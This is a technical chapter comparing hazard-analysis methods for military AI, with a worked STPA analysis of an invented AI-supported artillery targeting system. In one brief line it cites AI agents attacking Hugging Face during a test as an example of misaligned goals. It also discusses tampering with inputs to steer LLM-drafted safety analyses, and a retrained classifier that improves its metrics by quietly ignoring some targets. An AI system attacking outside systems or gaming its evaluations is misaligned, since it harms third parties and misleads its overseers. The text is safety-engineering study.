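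A fault tree for "the unit attacks a civilian vehicle" would show that a wrong label leads to an attack only if the officer who checks it also misses the error. The analysis would include the forest only if somebody thought of it.

A HAZOP team that wrote down "images of desert" as the intended input and applied the guide word "other than" would find the problem almost at once. A team that considered only the images' resolution and timing would miss it, and neither team would necessarily ask who had allowed the move.

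An analyst using STPA would ask when an order to use the classifier is unsafe. One answer is when the terrain differs from the terrain in the tests. The analyst would then use loss scenarios to explain why a commander might give that order, such as that the test report may never have reached the unit. The analyst would miss all of this if the control structure included the classifier and its operator but left out the commander.

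### Experiments and developers' claims

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) found no earlier experiment comparing FMEA, fault trees and STPA, so they ran one at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system: the software controlling a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warnings. The students wrote safety requirements for the software, with two hours of training and two hours of work per method.

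| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but yielded almost twice the share of requirements. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

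The three figures in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they show each method's share of the total output. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this recall, which normally means the proportion of real problems that someone finds. Nobody had a list of the real hazards to check against, and a group could score well by writing many trivial requirements. The types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. The experiment produced only nine group results, all from beginners. Leveson's team did not run it, but researchers at Stuttgart have developed software for STPA and so have some stake in the method.

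Many of the other favourable comparisons come from STPA's developers. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, refers to hundreds of evaluations and says that STPA did better in all of them. Such uniform results are a reason for caution, since people seldom publicise evaluations in which their own method did worse.

Leveson's most persuasive example is a nuclear power plant experiment for EPRI, a US electricity research institute, which compared STPA with FMEA, fault trees, event trees and HAZOP. Only the STPA analysis identified an accident that had already happened at the plant, which the analysts had not known about. This is a better test than counting requirements because there was a right answer to find, but it was only one accident. She also says that STPA found every cause in an independent conventional analysis of the warning system on the Army's Black Hawk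 helicopter, plus design flaws and human behaviour that the conventional analysis had missed.

Leveson also describes Navy escort vessels that collided twice during tests. An STPA study found scenarios that fault trees and FMEA had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings because the older approach had worked for 40 years. Leveson says that within two months of entering service, a vessel hit a submarine in one of the scenarios from the study. The story would be stronger evidence if she had also said how many of the study's scenarios never occurred.

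### The missile defence assessment

*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes one of the first uses of STPA on a real defence system. The US Missile Defense Agency was joining radars, command systems and interceptors from separate projects into one missile defence system. Each project had its own safety programme, but connecting the systems created new risks. The analysts drew the control structure and filled in a worksheet for every command, with an entry for each way it could be unsafe. They then searched the design documents and test records for evidence that the system prevented each dangerous case.

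The published examples use a fictional interceptor. Its "fire enable" command lets a launch station accept launch orders, and the hazard is an inadvertent launch. The analysts found two ways for the command to arrive wrongly:

- Operators could switch off every rule for marking a radar track as inactive. An old track would then count as a current threat, and a mistaken "weapons free" order would enable the launch station with nothing to shoot at.
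- During a test, someone could replace the simulator with a live interceptor. For a short time the fire control software would not know about the change, and could send a test command to the live launch station.

In both cases every component works as its designers intended. What the worksheet covers also depends on the choice of hazard. Pereira and colleagues set aside a missing "fire enable" command as a question of mission success, because it cannot cause an inadvertent launch. But a failure to launch is also a loss for the people under an incoming missile, so an analysis of missile defence should include it.

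Leveson says that two people who did not know the real system did the assessment in five months and found so many paths to inadvertent launch that the agency delayed deployment by six months. Pereira and colleagues, who worked for the agency and an engineering firm, report neither a number of paths nor a delay, but write that the results gave managers a sound basis for accepting risk. The assessment is good evidence that a small team can apply STPA to a very large weapon system, but nobody ran an older method alongside it for comparison.

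### The Royal Navy's Hawk exercise

The Royal Navy trains crews to defend against sea-skimming missiles by flying Hawk jets at their ships. To imitate a missile realistically, the jets must fly at about 50 feet, but the old Hawks have no radar altimeter, so pilots judge their height largely by looking at the waves. One jet struck the sea in 2000. The Navy raised the minimum height, which protected the pilots but gave the crews more warning than a real missile would.

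*Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP) applied to a Royal Navy Hawk jet* (Stanton, Harvey and Allison, 2019) analyses the problem with help from military and industry specialists. It names three hazards: the jet hits the sea, the jet hits the ship, and the crew gets inadequate training for a future attack. Because inadequate training is one of the hazards, flying higher no longer looks like a pure gain in safety. The control structure has seven elements, from the aviation regulator down to the sea, and the analysis identified 88 unsafe control actions.

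The number is less impressive than it looks because the team wrote a safety constraint for each unsafe control action, and some of these only restate the problem as an instruction. For example, the constraint for a risk assessment process that is "too vague" is that it "should not be too vague", which gives a designer or commander little to act on. Stanton and colleagues say that STPA revealed a wider range of risks than the Navy's earlier methods, but they did not rerun those methods on this exercise. They did not develop STPA, and Stanton helped to develop a rival method, EAST.

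### Rival systems methods and an imagined combat aircraft

EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) maps the tasks, people and information in a system as networks. In its "broken links" version, the analyst removes one connection at a time and considers what would happen. The Australian-led study *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) combined it with work domain analysis, which describes a system by its purposes, functions and physical parts. The study applied both methods to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's.

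The risks Salmon and colleagues identified fell into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment concerns an AI that pursues something other than what people intended, and enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities after handing tasks to machines. Salmon and colleagues conclude that existing defence design processes can handle most of the performance risks. They argue that conventional safety management has never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence, and they propose controls on developers, on the AI itself and on the wider organisation.

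The aircraft does not exist, so nobody can check such a list against it. But the goal alignment category already has a real counterpart in the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. The study also shows that methods other than STPA can look for hazards beyond broken parts. It did not include an STPA analysis of the same aircraft, so it cannot show which systems method is better.

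### Objections to STPA

STPA can be a lot of work, and Stanton and colleagues call it highly time-consuming. Each command can lead to four kinds of unsafe control action, and each of those to four kinds of loss scenario. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that analysts of a small system with 20 commands could have to examine 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. By this arithmetic, the work grows in proportion to the number of commands, not exponentially as they warn.

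Leveson answers that STPA needs far fewer resources than older techniques. In one of her examples, a team of experts spent months or years on a form of FMEA for a medical device and listed over 70 causes of accidents, while one "semi-expert" spent weeks on STPA and listed over 175. The two analyses differed too much in people and schedule to credit the method alone, and the Stuttgart students were slower with STPA. A better answer is that many worksheet entries take little time. If the hazard is inadvertent launch, for example, an analyst can dismiss a late "fire enable" command in a sentence. The analyst can also start with the commands that most influence the hazard.

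The results also depend on who does the analysis, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge. Two teams may draw different control structures for the same system, and every later step depends on that diagram. Pereira and colleagues argue that fault trees depend even more on the analyst, because the engineer must decide from experience alone which events to include. STPA's prompts help the analyst examine every command on the diagram, but not those of a commander the analyst forgot to draw. Two people should therefore draw the structure separately and compare their diagrams before anyone fills in a worksheet.

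A third complaint is that STPA gives no probabilities, which some authorities demand. Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023), in *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process*, explain that European military airworthiness criteria require numbers as well as descriptions. They propose linking selected loss scenarios to reliability block diagrams, which calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. They admit the results may be questionable for software and people.

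Leveson rejects such numbers for software and people because neither fails at random. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the classifier mislabels one image in 100 in the desert and that officers miss one error in ten. A fault tree that treats the two as independent gives one uncaught error per 1,000 images. In the forest, where the unit used the classifier, it mislabels 20 images in 100, and officers who have learned to trust it miss half the errors. The true rate there is one in ten, 100 times the fault tree's estimate, which was correct for the desert. But a manager who has 320 scenarios and money to fix 30 still needs some way to rank them, and STPA does not supply one.

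The hardest objection to STPA is that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Pereira and colleagues consider the work finished once the analysts have examined every control action. This stopping rule is useful, but it only guarantees that the analysts have covered the control actions in their own diagram. Thomas (2012) at MIT argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees overlook causes such as flawed requirements. The *STPA Primer* claims that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those that other techniques identify. The Stuttgart results cast doubt on that claim, since the groups using STPA missed 30 per cent of the requirement types on average. Analysts cannot prove completeness with FMEA, fault trees or HAZOP either, so the objection is more a reason to use a second method on the worst hazards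 than a reason to avoid STPA.

### Language models as drafting aids

Much of STPA consists of filling in a pattern, so engineers have begun to give the task to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of losses and hazards. Reviewers judged 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. In earlier studies that the team cites, about half or less of the output from older models was correct.

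These scores are probably too generous. The brake example comes from Leveson and Thomas's public handbook, which the model may have seen in training. The list of hazards also included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One was about a satellite failing to collect scientific data, yet the reviewers rated all 22 as useful. The test also measured only whether the model's suggestions were good, but a safety analyst needs to know what the model left out too.

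*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the drafting tool itself, treating it as a system with its own hazards. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or keep no record of which model produced which entry. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, a serious possibility in military work. The team derived 29 principles from these hazards and built them into its own tool. For example, the tool logs every call to the model and blocks the release of a final report with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason. It also creates an entry for every combination of command and type of unsafe action, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed.

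The team then used its tool to analyse the tool's own design. A strong pair of models recovered 26 of the 29 principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. The models' instructions already contained the principles, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have found them unaided. A test with 20 hostile prompts is more informative. The principles for writing the analysis raised the average safety score by 79 per cent, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier, more dramatic result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

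A careful team can use a language model to suggest additions after people have drawn the control structure and made their own first list. Starting with the model's list risks automation bias, because people can easily stop looking once they have a long, tidy table.

### Which method to use

For an AI system that advises people or acts under their orders, STPA is the best starting point. It covers the software, the operators and the commanders in one analysis, and the team can begin while the design is still a sketch. A team with only one week should analyse the whole system coarsely before examining any component in detail, because a narrow study of the classifier would have left out the commander with whom the problem lay.

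FMEA is the better choice for physical parts with known ways of failing, such as cameras, batteries and radio links. Fault trees suit a single event that everyone already fears, especially if a certifying authority wants a probability and the parts have a failure record. HAZOP works well for the data entering a model if the team includes someone who knows what conditions the training data covered. In a large headquarters where the main worry is who tells what to whom, EAST may reveal more than a diagram of commands.

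The methods combine well if STPA comes first. The team can then use its loss scenarios to decide which hardware failures to analyze with a fault tree, which parts with an FMEA and which data feeds with a HAZOP. If one of those studies reveals a cause that no scenario contains, the team should correct the control structure and reanalyze the affected commands.

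## A worked analysis of an AI-supported targeting system

The brigade in this example is invented, as are all its figures. It is fighting in farmland with scattered villages. A classifier searches the brigade's drone imagery and nominates objects as possible military targets. An analyst reviews each nomination, the brigade commander approves or refuses it, and an artillery crew fires.

Published analyses cover parts of such a system. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019) examines an autonomous drone meant to fly as a wingman to crewed fighters. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) examines an operator who approves or denies plans that software draws up for several drones. The operator's "approve" command closely resembles the brigade commander's. The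 US Army paid for the 2021 study.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to ask the people with a stake in a system what they value, then turn each value into a loss. For the brigade, the result might be:

- L-1: Civilians, or other people whom the law protects, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers, die or suffer serious injury.
- L-2: Soldiers of the brigade or its allies die or suffer serious injury.
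- L-3: The brigade fails in its mission.
- L-4: The fighting spreads to a state or area that the government did not intend to attack.
- L-5: Nobody can establish who approved a strike, on what evidence and under what authority.

The list leaves out the deaths of enemy soldiers who are still fighting, because attacking them is part of the mission. Analysts should write down such exclusions so that others can challenge them.

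Who may decide what goes on the list of losses is disputed. Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses, but also that a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder. A farmer who lives under the drone's flight path is a stakeholder because he could be killed, but he is neither a manager nor a customer, and he will never see the list because it is secret.

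In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), two serving US officers, analyse an imagined combat aircraft, and their list of losses includes value judgements they don't argue for. One loss is "loss of life or permanent total disability", which doesn't distinguish between crew and civilians. Using the severity categories of MIL-STD-882E, they put a death in the top category, together with equipment damage above $1 million and the loss of a tactical mission that significantly affects the wider strategy. They say that stakeholders should set the relative importance of losses themselves, but a manager who adopts the categories unchanged still gives a civilian's death the same severity as more than $1 million of damage to an aircraft.

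There are serious reasons to leave the decision to the ministry and the commander. They are legally accountable for the strikes, villagers cannot attend a secret workshop, and an enemy who knew which losses would stop a strike could exploit that knowledge. The law of war also protects civilians regardless of who writes the list of losses. The argument against is that officials feel the consequences of a missed target immediately, while most of the harm from a wrong strike falls on people they do not know.

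In civilian work, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to algorithms used by public bodies. It treats an algorithm's opacity as a hazard that takes a different form for the caseworker who uses it, the citizen it affects and the ombudsman who investigates a complaint. In the brigade's case, these would be the commander, the family of someone killed and a military investigator. L-5 is on the list because an analysis written only for the commander might lead to a system that shows an explanation on the approval screen and stores nothing for anyone else.

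L-1 also covers lawful harm to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, treats compliance with the law of targeting and tolerance for civilian harm as separate questions. A strike on an ammunition lorry that also kills a passer-by may be lawful, but the death still counts under L-1. If the brigade counted only unlawful deaths, nobody would look for ways to avoid the lawful ones.

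A workable compromise is to let the ministry decide which losses the analysis covers, while a legal adviser and a specialist in civilian harm can add losses that the project team cannot delete. The analysts can then derive hazards from these losses, and a constraint from each hazard.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The brigade fires on a person or object that is not a lawful military target | L-1, L-2, L-4 | The brigade must fire only on lawful military targets |
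| H-2: The brigade fires on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm is above the permitted limit | L-1, L-4 | The brigade must hold fire while the expected civilian harm is above the limit |
| H-3: An enemy preparing to attack the brigade remains free to do so | L-2, L-3 | The brigade must engage such an enemy before it can attack |
| H-4: The brigade fires into an area where it has no authority to fire | L-4, L-5 | The brigade must fire only inside its authorised area |
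| H-5: The brigade fires without a record of the evidence and the approval | L-5 | The brigade must store the evidence and the approval before it fires |

Each hazard describes the brigade as a whole. If a shell hits a tractor when nobody is near it, H-1 has occurred but L-1 has not. Without H-3, a system that never allowed anyone to fire would count as perfectly safe.

H-1 covers both civilians and friendly soldiers, as Gregorian and Yoo put "collateral damage" and "friendly fire" in one hazard. The analysts may want to split it later because the two groups need different controls. The brigade can track its own vehicles by radio, but it gets no position reports from farmers.

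Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for hazards that have already occurred. If the brigade has fired on the wrong object, it must detect the error, stop firing and get help to the injured.

### Step 2: the control structure

Gregorian and Yoo's control structure starts with the operators' superior officer and leaves programme management to a later analysis. That suits a study of an aircraft and its crew, but many of the brigade's false alarms originate in choices people made years earlier about training images and test sites. The control structure in this analysis therefore needs separate branches for development and operations, both under the ministry.

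| Controller | Main commands | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws, budgets and limits on use, to the ministry | Reports on use, casualties and investigations |
| Ministry | Policy, to the acquisition office; rules of engagement (orders on when force is allowed), to the commander | Test results; findings about strikes |
| Acquisition office | Requirements, then acceptance or rejection, to the vendor | Test data; errors found in service |
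| Vendor | The trained model and its updates, to the classifier | Images that the classifier got wrong, with the correct labels |
| Commander | Approval, refusal and cancellation, to the weapon crew; priorities and working hours, to the analysts | Evidence for each target and its age; confirmed results of strikes |
| Analyst | Search area and sensitivity, to the classifier | Nominations, full imagery and other intelligence; results of earlier reviews |
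| Weapon crew | Aim, fire and stop, to the weapon | Current status of the approval; where the last round landed |

The classifier has no row because it issues no commands in this design, and its nominations are feedback to the analyst. If it could also steer the drone's camera, it would need a row. Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that confusing a command with feedback rarely does much harm, because the fourth step covers faulty feedback anyway.

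One box for the vendor is enough at first. Rismani and colleagues count data curators, model developers, product managers and executives among the people who shape an AI system, so the analysts can divide the box if a scenario requires that detail. An arrow in the diagram means only that the design provides a way to give a command or send feedback. It does not guarantee that anyone obeys the command or sends the feedback.

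The analysts work out what feedback a controller needs from the controller's responsibilities. The commander must approve only lawful targets, so the commander's process model must include what the object is, who is near it, how old the information is and how often similar nominations have been wrong. Imagery, review and a date stamp can cover the first three, but the last requires somebody to find out what earlier strikes actually hit.

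This feedback on strikes is usually missing. A drone can film a burning vehicle, but a burnt-out tractor looks much like a burnt-out army lorry, and the site may lie behind enemy lines. Survivors' reports may not provide it either. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars into one such case. During the raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the friends, and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell whether the original identification was right.

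The gap also affects judgements about the technology as a whole. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline does not prove that Maven caused the rise in deaths, and Bureau of AI notes that policy changes contributed to the rise in Somalia. To settle the argument, somebody would have to compare confirmed results of strikes with and without the software.

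In the Minab school strike, the missing feedback was information about the target before the attack. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Target vetting, an extra check on the intelligence behind a target, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it.

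*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who blame the people who compiled the target lists. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record. An engineer can act on this without deciding whether people or software were to blame, because in either case the analyst's note about the site needed a way to reach the commander.

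### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The commander's "approve target" command can create a hazard in four ways. Johnson and colleagues marked the duration of an approval as "not applicable" because their operator approved a plan in a single act. The brigade's approvals stay valid for 30 minutes unless the commander cancels them, so their duration matters. In the table, UCA stands for unsafe control action.

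| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The commander does not approve a target when it is an enemy rocket launcher preparing to fire on the brigade | H-3 |
| Given | UCA-2: The commander approves a target when it is a civilian vehicle | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-3: The commander approves a target when the expected civilian harm is above the limit | H-2 |
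| Given | UCA-4: The commander approves a target when it is outside the brigade's authorised area | H-4 |
| Too early | UCA-5: The commander approves a target before the analyst has stored the evidence for it | H-5 |
| Too late | UCA-6: The commander approves a lorry after it has driven into a crowded market | H-2 |
| Held too long | UCA-7: The commander leaves an approval in force after civilians have come within range of the blast | H-2 |
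| Held too briefly | UCA-8: The commander ends an approval while a rocket launcher is still preparing to fire | H-3 |

Every entry names a controller, a command, how that command goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. Approving a target is normally part of the commander's job, so the entry has to state the circumstances that make it unsafe. These must describe the real situation, so UCA-2 refers to a civilian vehicle and not to what the commander believes it is.

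An approval also specifies a weapon and a number of rounds, so the analysts should add cases in which the commander approves the right target but too large a weapon, or too few rounds to stop a launcher.

UCA-2 stays in the table even though an analyst has already reviewed the target. STPA is a worst-case method, and if the team deleted every entry for which a safeguard exists, nobody would examine how the safeguards fail. Reversing an entry gives a constraint on the commander. Reversing UCA-7, for instance, gives the constraint that the commander must end an approval as soon as civilians come within range of the blast. A loss scenario has to explain what might prevent the commander from doing so.

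### Step 4: three loss scenarios

The first scenario explains UCA-2. A grain auger, a long tube that farmers tow behind a tractor, looks like a rocket launcher from above. In the past week the brigade has fired on three augers. Each time, the drone filmed a burning vehicle and the staff entered "launcher destroyed" in the strike log. Nobody could visit the sites. The log is the commander's only evidence of how well the system works, and it shows no mistaken strikes. When the classifier nominates another auger, the analyst, who has read the same log, confirms the target after 90 seconds. The commander approves the strike, believing that the classifier and the analyst have checked the target independently, although both relied on the same image.

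The strike log therefore needs a requirement: *an object the brigade has hit must remain "unconfirmed" until a source other than the original image and its reviewer identifies it, and the approval screen must show how many earlier strikes on that type of object were right, wrong or unconfirmed.* The commander would then have seen that none of the three strikes on launchers had been confirmed. An engineer can test the requirement by entering strikes without an independent source and checking that they stay unconfirmed. Confirmation may never come for strikes behind enemy lines, but a commander who knows it is missing is better informed than one whose log counts those strikes as successes. An enemy could also cause the same mistake deliberately by using decoys.

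In the next scenario, every command is correct. At 10:02 the commander approves a strike on an ammunition lorry parked in an empty yard. At 10:09 a family car stops beside it. The drone's pilot reports the car, and the commander cancels the approval at 10:10. The cancellation waits behind video traffic on an overloaded data link. The crew's screen still displays the approval, which was the last message to arrive, and the crew fires at 10:12.

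The commander reacted within a minute, but H-2 still occurred. *The crew must not fire unless its equipment has received confirmation of the approval within the past 30 seconds.* Under this rule, an enemy who jams the link could stop the crew from firing at a launcher that is about to kill them. The ministry might therefore allow a crew under attack to return fire under separate standing orders. The analysts would have to take those orders through the third step as well.

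Teams can easily neglect scenarios like this, in which a correct command fails to take effect. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed software that searches internal reports for risks to space programmes. They listed 69 scenarios that started from unsafe control actions and 86 that did not, so they would have missed more than half if they had stopped after the first group.

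The last scenario explains UCA-1. The software sorts the day's 386 nominations by the classifier's confidence. A rocket launcher under camouflage netting gets a low score and ranks 340th. Three analysts, each spending 3.7 minutes per nomination, will need about seven hours to reach it. After two hours, a second drone films soldiers loading rockets, but the new images do not change the launcher's place in the queue. The launcher fires before anyone has reviewed its nomination, so the commander never gets the chance to approve the nomination.

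*The software must order nominations by the threat they pose and the time left to act, and must alert an analyst within one minute when new information makes a waiting nomination urgent.* Johnson and colleagues based a similar recommendation on a scenario in which a plan became urgent while it waited for approval and nothing alerted the operator. They also describe software that revises its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. A queue that keeps reordering could have the same effect, so the brigade's software should not take away a nomination that an analyst has already opened.

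These three scenarios are a sample of the 130 that Johnson and colleagues wrote for their system. The full set led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

### False alarms and review time

The scenarios show only how a wrong approval can happen. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many wrong approvals to expect and how many analysts the brigade needs.

Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects in a day, of which 200 are military. The classifier finds 95 per cent of the military objects, which is 190, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,800 civilian objects, which is 196. The analysts therefore receive 386 nominations, of which 49 per cent are right, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that the classifier finds 95 per cent of targets. So many nominations are wrong because civilian objects outnumber military ones by 49 to one, the same problem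 that arises in a search for rare suspects.

If the reviewers reject 90 per cent of the false nominations, about 20 get through. If the commander approves everything that passes review, the crew receives 210 targets, of which nearly one in ten is wrong. Rushed reviewers who reject only half of the false nominations let 98 through, and 34 per cent of the crew's 288 targets are wrong. The calculation for wrong approvals is:

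wrong approvals = civilian objects × false-alarm rate × share of false nominations that pass review

For careful reviewers this is 9,800 × 0.02 × 0.10, or about 20.

At five minutes per nomination, the review takes about 32 analyst-hours. Three analysts on eight-hour shifts provide 24, which leaves 3.7 minutes for each nomination. These figures don't show how much worse a 3.7-minute review is than a five-minute one. The brigade would have to measure that by mixing images with known answers into the analysts' normal work.

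The brigade could also keep the full five minutes and accept that analysts will review only 288 nominations. That leaves 98 unreviewed (a number unrelated to the 98 false nominations that rushed reviewers let through). If those 98 expire, about 15 wrong targets get through and the brigade loses 48 true ones. If they go straight to the commander, about 64 wrong targets get through. The rule for unreviewed nominations is therefore a safety requirement, and the ministry should set it before the fighting starts.

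These results depend on several assumptions:

- The classifier's error rates in service match those in its tests.
- The classifier sees each object once.
- The reviewers keep every true target.
- The reviewers catch 90 per cent of the false nominations that the classifier actually produces, which are likely to be the hardest to tell from real targets.

We can change one figure at a time to see which assumption matters most. The table assumes five minutes per review throughout.

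| Change | Nominations | Share that are right | Review time | Wrong targets approved | Military objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 386 | 49% | 32 hours | 20 | 10 |
| The classifier finds only 45% of military objects | 286 | 31% | 24 hours | 20 | 110 |
| Only 20 of the 10,000 objects are military | 219 | 9% | 18 hours | 20 | 1 |
| Reviewers also reject 10% of true targets | 386 | 49% | 32 hours | 20 | 29 |
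| Reviewers reject only half of false nominations | 386 | 49% | 32 hours | 98 | 10 |
| The classifier wrongly flags 20% of civilian objects | 2,150 | 9% | 179 hours | 196 | 10 |

The assumption that reviewers keep every true target is too generous, since people who become more suspicious usually reject some real targets too. Rejecting real targets affects the mission and the brigade's own safety, but not the number of wrong approvals. The same is true of the classifier's detection rate, which is probably lower than 95 per cent. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. If the brigade's classifier did equally badly, it would miss 110 military objects, but there would still be 20 wrong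 approvals.

For civilians, the false-alarm rate matters most. Raising it to 20 per cent is a bigger change than the others in the table, but it is possible if the brigade moves to unfamiliar terrain. Careful reviewers would then let 196 wrong targets through, as many as would pass at the original rate if reviewers rejected none. More false alarms also leave less time to review each nomination, since 24 analyst-hours spread over 2,150 nominations allows 40 seconds for each. If reviewers working at that pace rejected only half of the wrong targets, 980 would get through.

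Repeated filming can also raise the number of false alarms. If the drones filmed each civilian object three times and the errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 576 civilian objects at least once, instead of 196. Real errors tend to repeat on the same object, so the true number would probably be between the two.

A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on local terrain before asking about the detection rate. The false-alarm rate alone does not determine whether the system is safe, because with the same classifier the brigade approves 20 wrong targets or 98, depending on how carefully its analysts can work.

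### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Many faulty analyses begin by listing causes as hazards. Crombie and Byrne's hazards include "backdoor malware in open-source NLP models" (NLP is natural language processing) and "too many false positives are identified". The malware belongs in a loss scenario, and "too many" is undefined without a number. A cause listed as a hazard usually implies its own fix. If the brigade had listed "the classifier raises false alarms" as a hazard, the team would have tuned the classifier and might never have examined the strike log or the data link.

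Errors in the table of unsafe control actions are easy to spot because they produce useless constraints. The entry "the commander approves a target and civilians die" gives a designer only the constraint that civilians must not die, because it describes a result instead of the circumstances. Entries containing "wrongly believes" have a similar fault because they specify one cause, which stops the team from looking for others.

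If nearly all the scenarios end with a careless analyst, the control structure is probably incomplete, and its diagram stops at the analyst's screen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, argues that bad decisions by individuals lead to accidents only when the system's structure allows them to. A reviewer should look for controllers that send commands but receive no feedback, and ask who decided how many analysts would be on shift.

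Some teams write lists such as "sensor failure, fatigue, poor training" instead of scenarios. Leveson and Thomas call this the most common mistake in the fourth step, because a list doesn't show how the factors combine. In the cancelled strike, neither the busy data link nor the screen that displayed the last message would have been dangerous alone. A scenario should give a sequence of events that a reader can follow and dispute.

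A reviewer can quickly check a finished analysis by picking the loss that interests the project team least and tracing it through the hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios to a testable requirement. For a targeting system, that loss will often be L-5, the loss of lawful accountability. The brigade's analysis fails this check so far. UCA-5 covers a missing record, but none of the three scenarios explains how the evidence could go missing, so the team still has to write at least one more scenario.

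## Adapting the analysis to learned components, teams and AI agents

The brigade's analysis treated the classifier as a component with two error rates. That worked because the classifier issues no commands and two people look at each nomination before anyone fires. Other defence projects use learned software for more, such as flying an aircraft beside a crewed one or choosing its own steps through a task on a computer network. Analysts then have to treat the software as a controller, and some of STPA's questions about controllers become very hard to answer.

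### What breaks when a controller learns from data

STPA attributes many unsafe control actions to errors in the controller's process model. After the Warsaw accident, engineers could find the stored values that represented the aircraft as airborne and the rule that blocked the reversers. A neural network instead converts inputs into outputs through a very large number of weights (numbers adjusted during training), and no engineer can reliably pick out the ones that represent "on the ground". An analyst can see that the network gave a bad command but usually has to guess why.

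The network's behaviour also has no written specification. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train software for control tasks, the software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. The reward formula takes the place of a requirement. If the formula has no penalty for near misses, training does not discourage them, and inspecting the finished network will not reveal the omission.

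Each update then produces a controller that nobody has analysed. Suppose the vendor retrains the brigade's classifier to stop it flagging grain augers, and the false-alarm rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent (all figures in this example are invented). The day's nominations drop from 386 to 288, exactly the number that three analysts can review at five minutes each, and wrong approvals fall from about 20 to 10. But the new version raises fewer false alarms partly by ignoring anything towed behind a tractor, including some of the enemy's rocket launchers. The test images contain almost no towed launchers, so the measured detection rate stays at 95 per cent. No reported figure gets worse, but the brigade now faces a danger that its hazard analysis does not cover.

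### Bringing development into the control structure

If the causes lie in training, the analysis must include the people who do the training. Few studies have done this. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none analysed a model's internal workings. Cars were the most common subject. Other papers covered ships, robots and a smart television, but none covered a weapon.

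Qi and colleagues' method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops to the control structure for each stage of a model's life, from preparing the data or simulator to training, evaluation and deployment. It also adds the layers inside the network, so that analysts can look for faults in a particular layer. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system for cars that uses reinforcement learning. They used the development loops to identify errors such as an incomplete reward formula and wrong training settings, and the layer diagram to identify errors such as a filter that takes in too large an area of the image and so loses detail.

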